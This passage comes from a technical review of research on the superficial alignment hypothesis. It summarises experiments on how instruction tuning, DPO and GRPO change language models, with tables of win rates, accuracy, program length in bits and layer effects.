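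This training rewarded correct answers, so the figures do not carry over directly to preference tuning. The same study found that supervised tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and changed them throughout the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' test on reasoning and mathematics problems and found a similar result. Supervised tuning shifted many words related to formatting and description, while GRPO affected a small set of tokens that mattered for correct reasoning.

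### Training on answers without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues asked how much of instruction tuning a model needs to follow instructions. They deleted the instructions from the 1,030 training examples in the LIMA dataset and trained Llama 2 7B on the answers alone. They then compared this model directly with the same base checkpoint trained on the full examples, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

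With Llama 2, the model trained on answers alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the base checkpoint won 2.4%. With OLMo 7B, an early Allen Institute model, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The second result matters because OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, whereas nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama 2.

One possible explanation is that many answers begin by repeating the question, which would reveal the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of LIMA's answers do this. After they removed most of the repetition, OLMo still had a win rate of 43.3%.

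They think the base checkpoint already connects instructions with suitable answers, but gives all such answers too little probability to write them. To check this, they measured how often

p(right answer | instruction) > p(answer to another instruction | instruction)

This held for 80.4% of pairs with the base version of Llama 2 and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, instruction tuning did not improve the models' ability to match answers to instructions. The measure is crude, since a long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, even when the long answer is correct.

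Training on a single kind of task also made the models follow other instructions. The table shows win rates against the model trained on the full LIMA data.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

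When the researchers asked how US states got their names, the model trained on mathematics gave a list of explanations, and the one trained on chess wrote out a chess game. The mathematics model's answers to general questions still tended to end in four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did.

Hewitt and colleagues got some instruction following with no training. They multiplied the base checkpoint's token probabilities by factors from three hand-written rules. One rule made the model more likely to stop as the answer grew longer, another discouraged repeated tokens, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. With all three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of its comparisons. Dropping any one rule reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

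All of these win rates are against a model trained on about a thousand examples with no preference tuning, so they don't measure what the rest of an assistant's training contributes.

### Evidence that tuning adds abilities

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much of the tuning is superficial. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into token scores. Chen and colleagues froze everything in Llama 2 except this output layer, which they trained to imitate the chat version's probabilities. The modified model can change its wording, but its earlier layers process the text exactly as the base checkpoint's do.

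| Test | 7B: base | 7B: new output layer | 7B: chat | 13B: base | 13B: new output layer | 13B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful answers (lower is better) | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the safety gain but only 53% to 62% of the gain in mathematics. It also matched the chat model's probabilities almost perfectly for roughly the first ten tokens, but less closely after that. This fits the finding that the early changes are mostly stylistic.

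In one example, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. With the new output layer, the model wrote steps similar to the chat model's but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The most likely first digit of that total was 8 for the base checkpoint and 6 for the chat model. Lin and colleagues' test would count this as one token among many, although it determines whether the answer is right.

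*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) studied instruction tuning alone, with increasing numbers of examples. Accuracy in mathematics, coding and two-step questions followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by a roughly constant factor. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling well beyond that.

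They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on about 1,000 examples from the general LIMA data and the other on about as many solved GSM8K problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version only 0.24%. Neither model is a base checkpoint, but the result shows that a preference score can be a very poor measure of ability when only one model writes like a chatbot. On two-step questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

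A final experiment tested whether tuning helps a model use facts it never saw in pretraining. The questions covered 100 news events from after the model's cutoff date. Some asked about the event directly, and others needed a second step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed artist. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Direct, no help | Two-step, no help | Direct, fact in prompt | Two-step, fact in prompt |
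|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 8 | 12 | 49 | 34 |
| Trained on LIMA | – | – | 58 | 48 |
| Trained on two-step questions | 32 | 27 | 86 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues take the rise from 34 to 71 as evidence that tuning taught the model to reason with new information. Part of the rise probably comes from better elicitation. The base checkpoint failed half of the direct questions even when the prompt contained the fact, so it often wasn't treating the prompt as a question to answer. Training on LIMA, which contains no reasoning exercises of this kind, accounts for 14 of the 37 points. The other 23 points are better evidence of an added skill, although a good prompt for the base checkpoint might have reduced them too.

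### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, as

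C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program might contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, and its length in bits includes the compressed size of all of these. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest at each level of performance. They tested SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and IFEval. For most experiments they used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, which avoids the instruction data that Olmo 3's developers add in mid-training.

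Very short programs sometimes had large effects. With a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes), Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems. Without a program, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4. The best IFEval scores required slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared the final checkpoints from before and after all training that followed pretraining. After pretraining alone, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. After the later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the results. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and that later training makes it much easier to reach.

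This framework also answers some of the earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, but a short program can be enough to do a task well even if doing it as well as possible takes a much longer one. Chen and colleagues' output-layer method needed longer programs than other methods to reach lower accuracy, so its failure in mathematics does not prove that the missing part is large.

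But some of the new results fit the hypothesis less well. The best GSM8K score the researchers got from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% before later training to 82.8% after it, and the best IFEval score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. Even with programs of several gigabytes, the pretrained checkpoint did not reach the later scores. Either the later training added something or the search missed better programs. The developers had also included training data for both tests in the later training, which could explain part of the increase.

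The definition sets no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial, so it turns a yes-or-no claim into a matter of degree. It also treats all later training as one stage. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training does not determine whether a model gains new capabilities. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced, and reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for change may only amplify what the model could already do.

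### What preference tuning does to the weights

Most tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis involve instruction tuning, alone or combined with RLHF. There is less evidence about preference tuning by itself. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in the weights in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*.

They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small matrix of changes, ΔW, for each part of the model. Any such matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

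ΔW = σ₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ · u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄ · u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each uvᵀ is one pattern of change, and σ is its strength. The researchers call the 16 strongest patterns the head and the remaining 48 the tail. In 12 settings using DPO or GRPO on Qwen and Llama models, training strengthened a few of the strongest patterns, while the weaker ones remained.

To find out what the head and the tail each do, they trained one model with DPO in two separate runs, one favouring short tasks and the other multi-step problems. They then added only the head or only the tail to the original weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

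| Part of the update | Short-task run: familiar | Short-task run: unfamiliar | Multi-step run: familiar | Multi-step run: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 16.1 | 8.6 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| Head and tail | 22.6 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| Head only | 0.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 17.5 |
| Tail only | 15.7 | 8.9 | 15.9 | 8.3 |

The tail alone did almost nothing, and the head alone changed the model a lot but often made it worse. On familiar tasks, the model improved only with both parts together. In the multi-step run, the full update lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 8.6% to 1.3%, while the head alone doubled it. When the researchers reworded the unfamiliar tasks, the full update made little difference (3.7% to 2.9%), but the head alone raised accuracy to 14.4%.

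Some of these changes may involve format more than skill. The scoring program reads only the text after the marker "FINAL:", so a model that solves a problem but omits the marker gets no credit.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the head from one run with the tail from the other. The mixed models behaved most like the run that supplied the head, which the researchers take to mean that the head carries each run's way of solving problems. More precisely, the mixed models behaved like the head alone. Adding the short-task run's own tail to its head changed scores by an average of 20 percentage points, but adding the other run's tail changed them by only about 3. The tail seems to work only with the head it was trained with.

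Training with only one part gave less informative results. When the researchers removed the tail after every training step, accuracy on familiar tasks in the short-task run rose from 13.9% to 16.3%, while normal training raised it to 27.8%. When they removed the head instead, average scores matched the starting checkpoint's to four decimal places. This suggests that removing the strongest patterns at every step left the model practically untrained, so the result is weak evidence of what the tail can learn.

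The split between head and tail is also less sharp than the names suggest. The effective number of patterns, which would be 64 if all were equally strong, fell from 43.6 early in one run to 41.5, then ended at 42.0. All the accuracy tests used artificial tasks with exact answers, so the study does not link either part to what judges prefer.

### Attention layers before and after DPO

Another study, *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), examined how DPO changes a model's internal computation. The starting checkpoints were already instruction-tuned, so the before-and-after comparison isolates preference tuning. One task gives the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining, and the preferred answer is the one in the passage.

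Llama 3 8B has 32 attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. The researchers switched off one layer at a time and measured

effect of a layer = margin with the layer on − margin with the layer off

where the margin is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other one. A positive effect means that the layer favours the preferred answer. In 283 of 300 prompts, at least one layer raised the margin by more than 0.5 and at least one other lowered it by more than 0.5. The model's answer therefore depends on the balance between layers that push in opposite directions.

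DPO changed each layer's effect by an average of 1.00. In 8 of the 32 layers, the average effect switched from favouring one answer to favouring the other. Although 11 layers still worked against the preferred answer after training, the share of replies containing that answer rose from 59.4% to 88.9% on a larger test.

The researchers then tried to get the same result without changing the weights. They learned small changes to the outputs of a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and trained between 256 and 16,384 numbers across their tasks. When they applied the changes only while the model read the prompt, 82.5% of Llama's replies contained the preferred answer. On summaries of Reddit posts, the method raised GPT-J's win rate against human-written summaries from 44.4% to 61.7%, close to DPO's 62.1%.

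So few trained numbers could hardly store much new knowledge, and the first task needs none because the answer is in the prompt. These results support the superficial hypothesis for narrow preferences like these, but they don't test whether preference tuning can add harder skills. The results also depend on whether a reply must only contain the preferred answer or consist of it alone. When the researchers applied their changes during both the prompt and the reply, 81.9% of Llama's replies contained the preferred answer, but none consisted of it alone. When they applied the changes only during the prompt, 64.7% of replies consisted of the answer alone, compared with 44.0% after DPO.
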